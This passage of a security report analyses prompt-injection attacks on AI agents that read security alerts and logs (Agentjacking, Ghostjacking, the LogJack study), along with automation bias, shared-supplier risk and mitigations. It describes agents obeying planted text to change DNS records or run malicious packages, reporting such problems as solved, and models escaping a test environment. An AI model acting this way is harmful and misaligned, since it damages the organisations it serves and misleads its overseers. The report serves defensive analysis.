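Tenet has a commercial interest in how people understand the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Tenet launched its product on 17 June, eight days after publishing Agentjacking, with $6 million from investors. The product simulates an agent's likely next actions and blocks risky ones. Tenet concludes in its post that the attack can only be caught at the agent while it runs, which is where its product works. The attack is simple and plausible, but Tenet's claim that other security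 tools can't detect it needs more scrutiny.

### Ghostjacking

On 9 August Tenet presented a wider version, Ghostjacking, at DEF CON 34. It had reported the findings in June to the three companies whose services it used: Sentry; Datadog, which monitors customers' software; and Cloudflare, whose firewall filters traffic to customers' websites.

| Service | How the attacker's text arrives | What happens next |
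|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The firewall blocks a hostile request and logs it | An agent reviewing the log changes the company's DNS records |
| Datadog | The attacker uses a public key to add a fake error | An engineer's agent runs a malicious package, which steals cloud credentials |
| Sentry | The attacker uses a public key to send a fake error report | Sentry's own AI agent endorses the fake repair, and a coding agent carries it out |

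In the Cloudflare attack, the firewall correctly blocks a request containing hostile text but keeps a word-for-word record of it for the SOC. When an analyst asks an AI agent to investigate the blocked request, the agent treats the planted text as a security finding that it should fix. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the agent in the demonstration had one connector for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing its settings. The agent redirected the company's web and email traffic to the attacker's domain, then reported the problem as solved.

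This attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent, and even 56 percent would be alarming.

Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share that use Cloudflare (42 percent) or Datadog (48 percent) at all, but a company can use Cloudflare without giving an AI agent access to its settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, and confirmed that six of them were in the Fortune 500. Those six are a little over 1 percent of the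 list, though Tenet's search may have missed some.

The Sentry version adds a second agent, Sentry's own Seer, which reads the fake report and includes the attacker's repair in its analysis. A coding agent such as Cursor then receives the repair as Seer's finding. This could defeat a defence that marks text from outsiders as untrusted, because the text now comes from Sentry's software.

According to Tenet, the three companies acknowledge that they can't fix this kind of vulnerability at their end. This is more plausible for Cloudflare's log, which has to record what attackers send, than for Seer. Sentry runs Seer itself and could presumably stop it from passing on repairs that appear only in a stranger's report. Before the conference, Anthropic fixed a separate flaw in its Claude Desktop program that let a hostile document send data out.

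### LogJack

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested the same danger with more models and a published method. Shah, who works at Amazon but did this research independently, wrote 42 texts and placed them in real cloud resources such as error logs and reports from automated builds. Thirty-two contained a planted command, which might give an attacker more permissions, steal data or run outside code. The other ten were harmless controls, including reports of resolved incidents.

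Eight models each investigated every text five times under each of three sets of instructions. One told the model to investigate and fix problems, another to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third pressed it to apply any fix directly. The models had tools for running commands, but Shah's software intercepted every command before it took effect. The table gives the results for the instruction to investigate and fix. For each model, the first two columns cover 160 trials with planted commands, and the last covers 50 trials with harmless texts.

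| Model | First dangerous command was the planted one, word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
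| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but in nearly a fifth of the trials it ran another command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands after the harmless texts, so the planted text probably influenced it. The middle column is weaker evidence of influence for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran dangerous commands about as often after the harmless texts. Llama ran them after 44 percent of the harmless texts, so an agent like it could damage a company's systems even without an attacker.

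Six of the eight models at least sometimes ran outside code from a planted command. The two Claude models never did, even when Shah pressed them in the instructions to apply fixes. In one case Gemini identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data out, and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The Gemini case supports this, but the totals for the Claude models don't prove it. Sonnet noticed planted text in 115 of 160 trials and ran dangerous commands in 31, and those 31 could all be among the 45 trials in which it noticed nothing.

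Shah's instruction to report without fixing anything worked much better than Tenet's warning about untrusted text. Llama still ran planted commands in 30 percent of trials, but Gemini's rate fell to 1.9 percent and no other model's rate exceeded 0.6 percent. The instruction was easier to follow because the model didn't have to decide which text to trust, but it also meant giving up automatic repairs.

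Filters for prompt injection hardly helped. Google's detected none of the 32 planted commands, while Microsoft's and an open-source filter each detected one. Amazon's doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return. The filters did detect the same commands when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log, so the ordinary log text seems to have disguised them. Checking the commands that a model was about to run worked somewhat better, since dangerous commands often have recognisable patterns. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in another experiment, cleaning telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

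### Why one model scored 0 and 90 percent

According to SC Media, Tenet's Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. In LogJack, the same model never ran a planted command word for word. Tenet also used Datadog to get it to run a malicious package.

Shah counted a hijack only if the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one, whereas Tenet required the agent to make a harmful change but accepted any wording of the command. This difference can explain only part of the gap, because Sonnet ran dangerous commands of any kind in just 19.4 percent of Shah's trials.

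The attacker's preparation probably matters more. Shah wrote 32 texts in advance and used them on every model, so the 0 percent result applies only to those texts. Tenet designed its attacks for particular services and agents. In one laboratory test, it had one AI model develop an attack on another, and the attacking model used each refusal to find a version that the other would accept. A determined attacker would also test versions beforehand and use only the one that worked best.

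The two studies also used different software around the model. Tenet tested Claude Code, which gives the model its own instructions and tools, and the text arrived through a connector to a real service. Shah used a simple agent built for the experiment. Neither study varied the software while keeping the model and the text the same, so it is unclear how much of the gap the software explains.

LogJack is useful for comparing models, but an agent that scores 0 percent on it may still be unsafe. Tenet's figure shows that a well-prepared attack can succeed against a model that resists many ordinary ones. Neither study tested the models on sale in late 2026.

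### What a defender could still see

Tenet calls Agentjacking "invisible to every security control" because each step is authorised. This is partly true, since access controls check whether an account is allowed to do something, and a developer's account is allowed to install packages. A SOC that looks for unusual behaviour might not react either, because developers routinely install packages.

But an authorised action can still be unusual, and these attacks would leave traces in several places.

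| Record | Attacks that run code | Attack on DNS records | Why a SOC might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | The agent reads an error report, then runs a command from it | The agent reads about a blocked request, then edits DNS records | The company may not keep these records or compare one action with the next |
| Network traffic | A package download, then data leaving for an unfamiliar address | Little of note, since the agent contacts only Cloudflare | Downloads are routine, and the data may look like other web traffic |
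| Activity on the computer | A newly installed package opens files that contain keys | Nothing | The developer's own tools open these files too |
| Configuration changes | Possibly none | A DNS record points to an unfamiliar destination | The change comes from an account that may make it |

Tenet's own advice weakens its claim. Tenet recommends blocking an agent's outgoing network connections by default, and says this alone stops the malicious download and the data theft. A strictly configured firewall can therefore stop the attacks that run code, but it wouldn't stop the DNS attack, because the agent has to contact Cloudflare to do its job. Marlow could catch the DNS attack by comparing its DNS records with a list of expected destinations, although some email might reach the attacker first.

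The test at more than 100 organisations is also weak evidence that security products would miss a real attack. Tenet's package was harmless, so a product that looks for malicious behaviour had little to detect. The package presumably also contacted Tenet, since Tenet could count the organisations that had run it, and those organisations could have recorded that traffic.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests further checks for a related attack, in which someone falsifies telemetry so that a coding agent recommends a malicious library. One check compares the events a program sent with those the monitoring system received. Another looks for a single source that contributes far too much of the data. Neither would help much against Agentjacking, because the reports come from strangers' browsers, which the company can't check, and a single report is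 enough. The paper's third check, an audit of configuration changes, would help with the attack on DNS records.

Even with good records, a SOC may find out too late, because a package can copy a developer's keys within seconds.

### Attacks on real victims

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hijacking a victim's AI agent through a planted security alert or error log. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Researchers testing Agentjacking did reach agents at real organisations, but they did no damage. A real attack could go unrecognised if investigators saw only that a developer had installed a malicious package.

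The nearest known case involves Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone could submit a report and that Claude could run commands while reading it. An attacker could therefore have used a report to run code, tampered with temporary files that Claude shared with Cline's release system, and gained access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

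The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the faulty set-up within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

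Cline's agent read reports from the public instead of security alerts, but it had the same dangerous combination of exposure to strangers' text and permission to run commands. It is less certain whether the intruder used the agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that someone "reportedly" exploited it, and Khan says he tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder got the token.

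## What an organisation risks by depending on AI detection

An AI agent that reads security alerts can harm a company by taking a wrong action. AI detection can also harm a company that relies on it if it misses an attack or stops working.

A company's dependence on a detection tool is the loss it would suffer if the tool were wrong, deceived or absent, which the tool's average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose Marlow Freight and a competitor buy the same AI detector, which catches 95 percent of attacks. Marlow keeps its night analysts and its older detection rules, while the competitor lets its night staff go and switches the old rules off. If the detector crashes on a Saturday night, Marlow's analysts have more work to do and must rely on the older rules, but the competitor has nobody watching until Monday.

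Roughly:

expected loss = chance that the tool fails × loss when it fails

A more accurate tool fails less often, but a company may well come to depend on it more, because a reliable tool gives it less reason to pay for a backup. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a detector resists deception, since an attacker who has learned what it overlooks can exploit that gap every time.

### What a second check is worth

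Suppose 100 attacks reach Marlow. The AI misses 5 of them, and a human analyst who examined everything would miss 20. How many get through depends on how the AI and the analyst work together.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Attacks missed | Missed if an attacker can make the AI clear everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Assumed | 5 | 100 |
| Human alone | Assumed | 20 | 20 |
| Both check everything, with independent errors | 5 × 0.20 | 1 | 20 |
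| Both check everything, but the human misses whatever the AI misses | 5 × 1.00 | 5 | 100 |
| The human checks only what the AI escalates | 5 + (95 × 0.20) | 24 | 100 |

If their errors are independent, the analyst is as likely to spot an attack the AI missed as any other attack, so the analyst catches four of the AI's five misses and one gets through. If the analyst misses every attack that the AI misses, all five get through. The AI catches the other 15 attacks that the analyst misses, but the analyst catches none that the AI missed. In the last arrangement, nobody checks the five attacks that the AI clears, and the analyst wrongly dismisses 19 of the 95 that the AI escalates.

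When the AI and an analyst both check everything, the share of attacks missed is *m* × *q*, where *m* is the AI's miss rate and *q* is the analyst's miss rate on attacks the AI has missed. A vendor can measure *m*, but *q* also depends on Marlow's analysts and how they work. Suppose Marlow's AI and analysts check independently and together miss 1 percent of attacks. If Marlow then buys a more accurate AI that misses 2 percent and drops the human check to save money, it will miss twice as many attacks as before.

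*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) found a similar drawback in a simulation. The system raised an alert for 98.4 percent of attacks, and the analysts recognised 90 percent of the attacks they reviewed. When they reviewed every alert, the final detection rate was 88.5 percent (about 0.984 × 0.90). But the false-alarm rate fell to 0.7 percent, from 12.6 percent when analysts had time to review only a few alerts.

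A second AI model can do the checking instead of a person, but it also needs some independence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using a language model to investigate alerts, and found that a review in the same context could add errors instead of correcting them. The researchers then built a system in which the model must state its conclusion before it is reviewed in a separate context. With the same model and alerts, the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4 to 3.1 percent. The new system also required stronger evidence before closing an alert, so the separate review may account for only part of the improvement.

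### Do analysts accept the AI's answer too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes: people follow incorrect advice, or they miss problems that the tool didn't flag. Either kind of error can raise *q*.

The most direct evidence from security comes from Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and a short explanation for each email, and 52 worked without the agent. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know that an AI was involved.

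The agent had judged all of these emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. For example, he changed the verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and added a plausible reason. The table shows how often analysts judged each kind of email correctly.

| Email | With the AI's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the AI said so | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, and the AI said so | 86% | 65% |
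| Harmless, but the AI called it malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, but the AI called it harmless | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are too large to attribute to chance. When the AI wrongly marked malicious emails as safe, analysts missed 46 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for analysts without AI. If Marlow's analysts behaved the same way and their AI missed 5 attacks in every 100, they would miss an average of 2.3 of those 5, compared with 0.85 if they worked without AI.

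The analysts had good reason to trust the AI. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95 percent correct, and those verdicts made them much better at recognising harmless email. But a human check can improve on the AI only when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the analysts did much worse than they would have done without the AI.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the percentages amount to about 26 people out of 56 and 9 out of 52. The analysts' pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, which may have encouraged them to accept the verdict. The planted errors also used emails that were easy for the real agent to classify. Emails that a real AI wrongly clears may be harder for people too, in which case *q* would be higher even without automation bias.

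Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the AI agent clears, since they would mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. This saves a lot of time, but if an attacker finds wording that the agent accepts, no analyst will see the email.

Most other evidence on automation bias comes from outside security. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from about 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

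Other studies found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had little stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security advice when they thought it came from an AI. Bono's analysts were professionals doing a realistic task, so his result deserves more weight here than the students', but it comes from a single experiment by a company that sells the tool.

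### Skills that analysts stop using

Bono's analysts had learned their trade before they started using the agent. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations, and over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that people skip a review because the model has been right so far, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over. One analyst expected SOCs to end up with a generation of staff who couldn't work without AI, and compared this to people losing the ability to read a conventional map.

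These are predictions, and the study didn't test anyone's skills. The concern is still plausible because junior analysts learn partly by working through routine alerts, which are also the easiest work to give to an AI. Some interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes. If they are right, a SOC that stops training juniors may eventually have nobody who can check its AI.

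Marlow might not notice its analysts losing practice while the AI was working. Suppose their miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent. If the AI and the analysts miss attacks independently, the share missed by both rises from one in 100 to two in 100. If the AI then fails, the analysts miss 40 in 100 attacks instead of 20.

AI can also take over work that teaches analysts very little. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe a university SOC where analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into another and only a small part of it judging alerts. If an assistant does the copying, analysts still judge the alerts, which is the skill that needs practice. One security chief also told Thurner and colleagues that a language model had made training new staff much faster.

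### When many organisations share a supplier

Two AI products from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Thurner and colleagues note that security tools are typically built on general-purpose models and may inherit their limitations. If Marlow buys two detectors that use the same model, an attack that evades one may well evade the other, and *q* could be close to 1.

Organisations that share a detector can also lose it at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a detector that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one company loses its detector on an average day, and it can call on outside help. If all 1,000 use the same detector, the average is still one company a day, but they may all lose it on the same day and compete for the same repair teams.

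The CrowdStrike outage shows how many organisations a fault in shared detection software can disrupt. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, its detection software. The update made Falcon try to read data that wasn't there, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had received it couldn't restart normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

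A faulty update caused the outage, not an attack or an error by an AI model, so the outage can't show how likely AI detectors are to fail together. It does show that an organisation can't judge how much damage a detector could do when it breaks by how well it catches malware. A blind spot shared by many AI detectors would be harder to notice than a crash, because the computers would keep working.

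Attackers can also get in through a shared supplier, as criminals did by tampering with the security scanner Trivy. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) describes two later cases involving ARTEX, the AI attack tool that also featured in October's thefts of model keys. Attackers broke into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and reached the Microsoft cloud accounts of at least 2,250 customers. Other attackers broke into the security company Barracuda with a credential that Barracuda had failed to revoke after it stopped working with a supplier. They reached the stores of credentials that Barracuda uses to collect data from its customers' systems. Barracuda's logs weren't detailed enough to rule out theft, so it replaced all of those credentials.

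### What AI detection gains

A company that gives up AI detection also takes a risk. The human analyst in the example misses only 20 attacks in 100 because they have time to examine everything. Few SOCs have that much time, because most of their alarms are false.

If Marlow's analysts can examine only half of the alerts and can't tell in advance which half matters, they see 50 of the 100 attacks, catch 40 and miss 60. If the AI picks out a set of alerts small enough for them to examine in full, they catch 76 and miss 24. Analysts working alone would do better than that only if they could examine more than 95 percent of the alerts (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76). The arrangement that looked worst in the earlier table is therefore a large improvement for an overloaded SOC.

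Bono's experiment supports this. Analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, if they looked only at emails the AI had flagged. That figure is for a set of emails of which about 12 percent were malicious, and it assumes the AI classified them all correctly. With a higher share of malicious emails and an AI that missed a fifth of them, analysts still found 3.1 times as many per minute. About 83 percent of the improvement came from having fewer emails to review, and most of the rest came from the AI's verdicts and explanations.

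The AI also reduced false alarms. Analysts without AI were right 42 percent of the time when they called an email malicious, compared with 88 percent for analysts using an AI that made mistakes. Analysts with that AI caught 70 percent of the malicious emails and those without AI caught 79 percent, but chance could explain this gap. Based on these results, Microsoft's agent saves a great deal of time, but its effect on missed attacks depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

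Banstola and colleagues studied AI assistance in daily work. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's SOC for about fourteen months and built an AI assistant there. Experienced colleagues used it during the last four months. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, but its tools couldn't change any of the SOC's systems. Analysts reused its output in more than 90 percent of cases, and those who used it most saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time per ticket.

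The time saved is approximate, because the researchers compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. The high rate of reuse shows that analysts found the reports useful, but not whether they accepted some of them too readily. The researchers found that people adopted the assistant more when they could easily check its evidence, which suggests that at least some of the trust was deserved.

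### Attackers who move in minutes

Time saved on each alert matters more when attackers are fast. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, December 2026) described an intrusion that Microsoft investigated at an unnamed internet provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder was reading subscriber records, including names, addresses and phone numbers, about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. The intruder also placed web shells, small programs for controlling a server through web requests, on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes.

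When the compromised servers couldn't connect directly to an outside address, the intruder found another machine inside the network with a different route and set up a relay within minutes. The intruder stole data while spreading to other servers. Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for authorised security tests, because the servers had contacted an address that hosted the platform's control page. But Microsoft couldn't tell how the intruder and the AI had divided the work, so the case is better evidence of how fast attacks have become than of what AI contributed.

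The usual measure of this speed is breakout time, the period between an intruder's initial access and lateral movement to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds for criminal intrusions in 2025. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average as 48 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2025 report and almost two hours in its 2018 report.

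Attacks have probably become faster since. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time but hasn't agreed on a replacement. Its executives think AI agents leave too little of a gap to measure. One of them estimates that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. In July 2026 an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. A decoy may be easier to break into than a real company, so the result shows what an agent can do under good conditions.

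A report by the security company Rapid7 found that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* concluded that AI hadn't brought "a sea change for practical defense". CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell AI detection and benefit from alarm about the speed of attacks, but Rapid7 and Sophos sell security products too. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a minority of very fast attacks can cause serious damage while most attacks remain slower.

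### What a slower SOC would miss

A SOC without AI might still detect many of these attacks, but too late to stop them. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, two alerts already in the queue take up 20 of the average 29 minutes before breakout. At the internet provider, the intruder was reading subscriber records before an analyst could have finished investigating a single alert. According to TechSpot, the FBI describes intrusions with ARTEX as "noisy", meaning they set off many alerts, but the tool can spread through a network faster than most people can investigate. Almost half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intrusion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*).

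A slower SOC has a better chance against intruders who move slowly. The intruder at Mittwald had undetected access for eight days, so even an analyst who took a day over each suspicious event could have limited the damage. A SOC without AI can also use fixed rules and signatures, which block known attacks within seconds. It loses speed only on alerts that fixed rules can't settle.

Faster detection helps only if someone acts on it. Columbus describes a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. The volunteers say AI agents carried out most of the attack. The institute detected it in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response, and needed another nine hours to contain it, so instant detection would have saved only 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours. The volunteers had to gather in person, so a professional SOC should respond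 faster, but even a one-hour response would have come too late for the internet provider's subscribers. To respond within minutes, Marlow would probably have to let software lock accounts or disconnect computers without waiting for a person, and a false alarm could then shut down the booking website just as quickly.

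## Measures that limit the damage

Marlow Freight's assistant can reach seven points on the access graph. Two routes lead to the customer database, one through the cloud account and the other through the booking website's code. If Marlow only stops the assistant from approving its own code changes, an attacker can still reach all seven points, because the administrator key opens the route through the cloud account. If Marlow only replaces that key with one that reads performance figures, the attacker can still reach five. With both changes, the attacker can reach only the mailbox, the repository and the hauliers' portal. Marlow can cut off the portal too by sending the portal's password-reset links to a different mailbox.

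These measures reduce what an attacker gains by hijacking the model, but they don't make it harder to hijack. They also require a developer to review each website fix and a person to add computing capacity when traffic rises, which was one of the jobs Marlow bought the assistant to do.

### Where the Vercel chain could have broken

In the Vercel breach, the intruder went from the AI vendor Context.ai through one employee's Google account to keys that Vercel's customers had stored, and each step depended on access that someone could have removed.

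| Link | What would probably have cut it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Infected Context.ai computer to the company's cloud | Logins tied to a physical device, with sessions that expire quickly | Devices for all staff and more frequent logins |
| Context.ai's cloud to its users' tokens | A separate token store that ordinary staff accounts can't read | Engineering work, and slower repairs when a connection fails |
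| Stolen token to the employee's Google account | An administrator's approval for outside apps, or a narrower grant than "Allow All" | Delays for employees, or agents that can do less |
| Google account to Vercel's internal systems | A separate login for those systems | One more login for staff |
| Internal systems to customers' variables | Variables that nobody can read back unless the customer chooses otherwise | Developers must keep their own copies of the values |
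| Variables to customers' other services | Keys that expire soon or work only from expected addresses | Automatic renewal, and address lists that someone must maintain |

The measure in the fifth row has the best evidence, because the intruder got only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel says it has since introduced stronger defaults for managing variables. The measure in the fourth row is the most speculative, because a separate login would have helped if the intruder reused the Google login, but not if they found another credential in the employee's mail.

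For Vercel, the third link was probably the easiest to break. The company controlled its own Google settings, and refusing the app access there would have stopped the intruder before they reached any customer's data. However, an administrator might have approved the app, since it had no known problems when the employee signed up.

Context.ai had another chance to limit the damage in March, when it found the intruder in its cloud environment. It could have revoked every user's token without waiting for evidence of theft. All its users would have had to reconnect their accounts, perhaps unnecessarily. But if the intruder hadn't yet used the Vercel employee's token, revoking it would have stopped the attack on Vercel.

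Vercel sensibly advises its customers to turn on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, but this would not have protected the employee's account if the intruder used a stolen token, as Context.ai believes. Vercel also published the identifier of Context.ai's app, which was more directly useful because administrators could search for it and remove the app's access. Vercel thought the compromise might affect hundreds of the app's users across many organisations.

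### Tokens, keys and identities

Limiting a credential's permissions and lifetime restricts what an attacker who steals it can do, and for how long. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, with extra permissions granted only for the action that needs them. Marlow's assistant could receive ten minutes' permission to start servers when traffic surges. An attacker who copied its credentials at any other time would then get no control over the cloud account.

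Short access token lifetimes help less when a thief can also copy a refresh token. Agents that work while their users are away usually need refresh tokens, so a narrow scope matters more for them than a short lifetime.

Another option is to keep the key away from the agent. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests using a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the key to each outgoing request. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't copy the key and use it later from another computer. In the marimo intrusion, the cloud keys were on the notebook server, and the intruder later used them from a series of outside addresses.

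Each agent should also have its own identity. If the assistant and the old backup program share a key, cancelling that key also stops the backups, so staff may hesitate to do it during an attack. With separate keys, they can cut off the assistant at once. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key not listed in it. The drawback is that companies already neglect their service accounts and would have many more to look after.

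### Isolating the servers

The intruder's first step in the marimo case worked because the notebook was open to the internet. Marlow could put its notebook behind a private company network, and the analyst who works from home would have to connect to that network first.

This kind of advice hasn't changed much since AI attackers arrived. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that attackers' AI tools exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques, only faster and against more organisations. The alert first recommends limiting what is reachable from the internet and installing security updates promptly.

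Isolation also limits what leaves a server. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the NCSC's four levels of network restriction:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It can reach nothing outside, because the model runs in the same enclosure.

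Marlow's assistant needs to reach the mail provider, the repository and the cloud account, so a list of approved destinations is the strictest limit that would still let it do its present job. Such a list would have blocked the March LiteLLM malware from sending stolen keys to the attackers' look-alike address. It wouldn't stop a hijacked assistant from emailing customer records to a stranger, because the mail provider has to be on the list. In EchoLeak, the data similarly left through an approved Microsoft service.

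Read-only access doesn't fully prevent damage either. Heaton points out that fetching a web address can trigger a confirmation or a password reset, so an agent that is only allowed to read the web can still change things.

The NCSC also expects that an agent may find weaknesses in the environment that contains it. OpenAI's models did this when they broke out of a test environment before attacking Hugging Face. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation, each tested regularly. For the riskiest work, it recommends an environment with no network connection and all the tools downloaded beforehand. But few companies could run a customer-service assistant on a disconnected machine.

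### Pinned and verified packages

Pinning protects a company from new malicious releases if the pin identifies the file itself and not just its label. Pinning to a label would have given no protection in the Trivy attack. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, is safer. Any change to the file changes the hash, so an installer set to accept only the original hash will reject the altered file.

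A digital signature only shows who released a file. Checking it would not have exposed October's malicious LiteLLM release, which carried a genuine signature.

A company that installed only releases at least three days old would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious versions were on PyPI for a few hours at most. But some new releases fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and CISA wants companies to install those quickly. Marlow could let urgent security fixes skip the wait after someone has checked them. An attacker might then disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, but that is harder than compromising everyone who updates automatically.

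The Australian Signals Directorate recommends an approved list of tools and versions, together with a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components inside a program. As soon as LiteLLM announces a breach, Marlow can use the inventory to find which machines contain LiteLLM, including those where another package installed it, although the inventory doesn't block anything itself.

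### Revoking access after a breach

Aqua, Cline and LiteLLM each left an exposed credential active, and attackers used it in 2026. Checking whether the service still accepted the old credential would have caught the mistakes at Cline and LiteLLM. This check takes a minute, but it helps only with credentials that someone remembers, so a company also needs a list of the tokens each system holds. Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project, or a whole Vercel account, doesn't disable the keys stored there, because other services still accept them.

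Revocation alone may be too slow for a hijacked agent. The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug", and Turner reports that this may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program. Marlow would then have to answer customers by hand for a while. Mittwald accepted a similar disruption when it switched off its connector.

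### Recognising hostile text or restricting the agent

A filter tries to recognise a malicious instruction before the model acts on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including filters, and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. David C of the NCSC sees some value in techniques that make injection harder, such as marking which text came from outside, but warns against products that claim to stop it. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several attempts to get an injection right and the failures may reveal them.

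The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit the resulting damage. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, Marlow's assistant could do only what the stranger could, such as look up the stranger's own booking. It couldn't open other customers' messages or change the website. If the email reported a real fault on the website, a clerk would have to pass it on.

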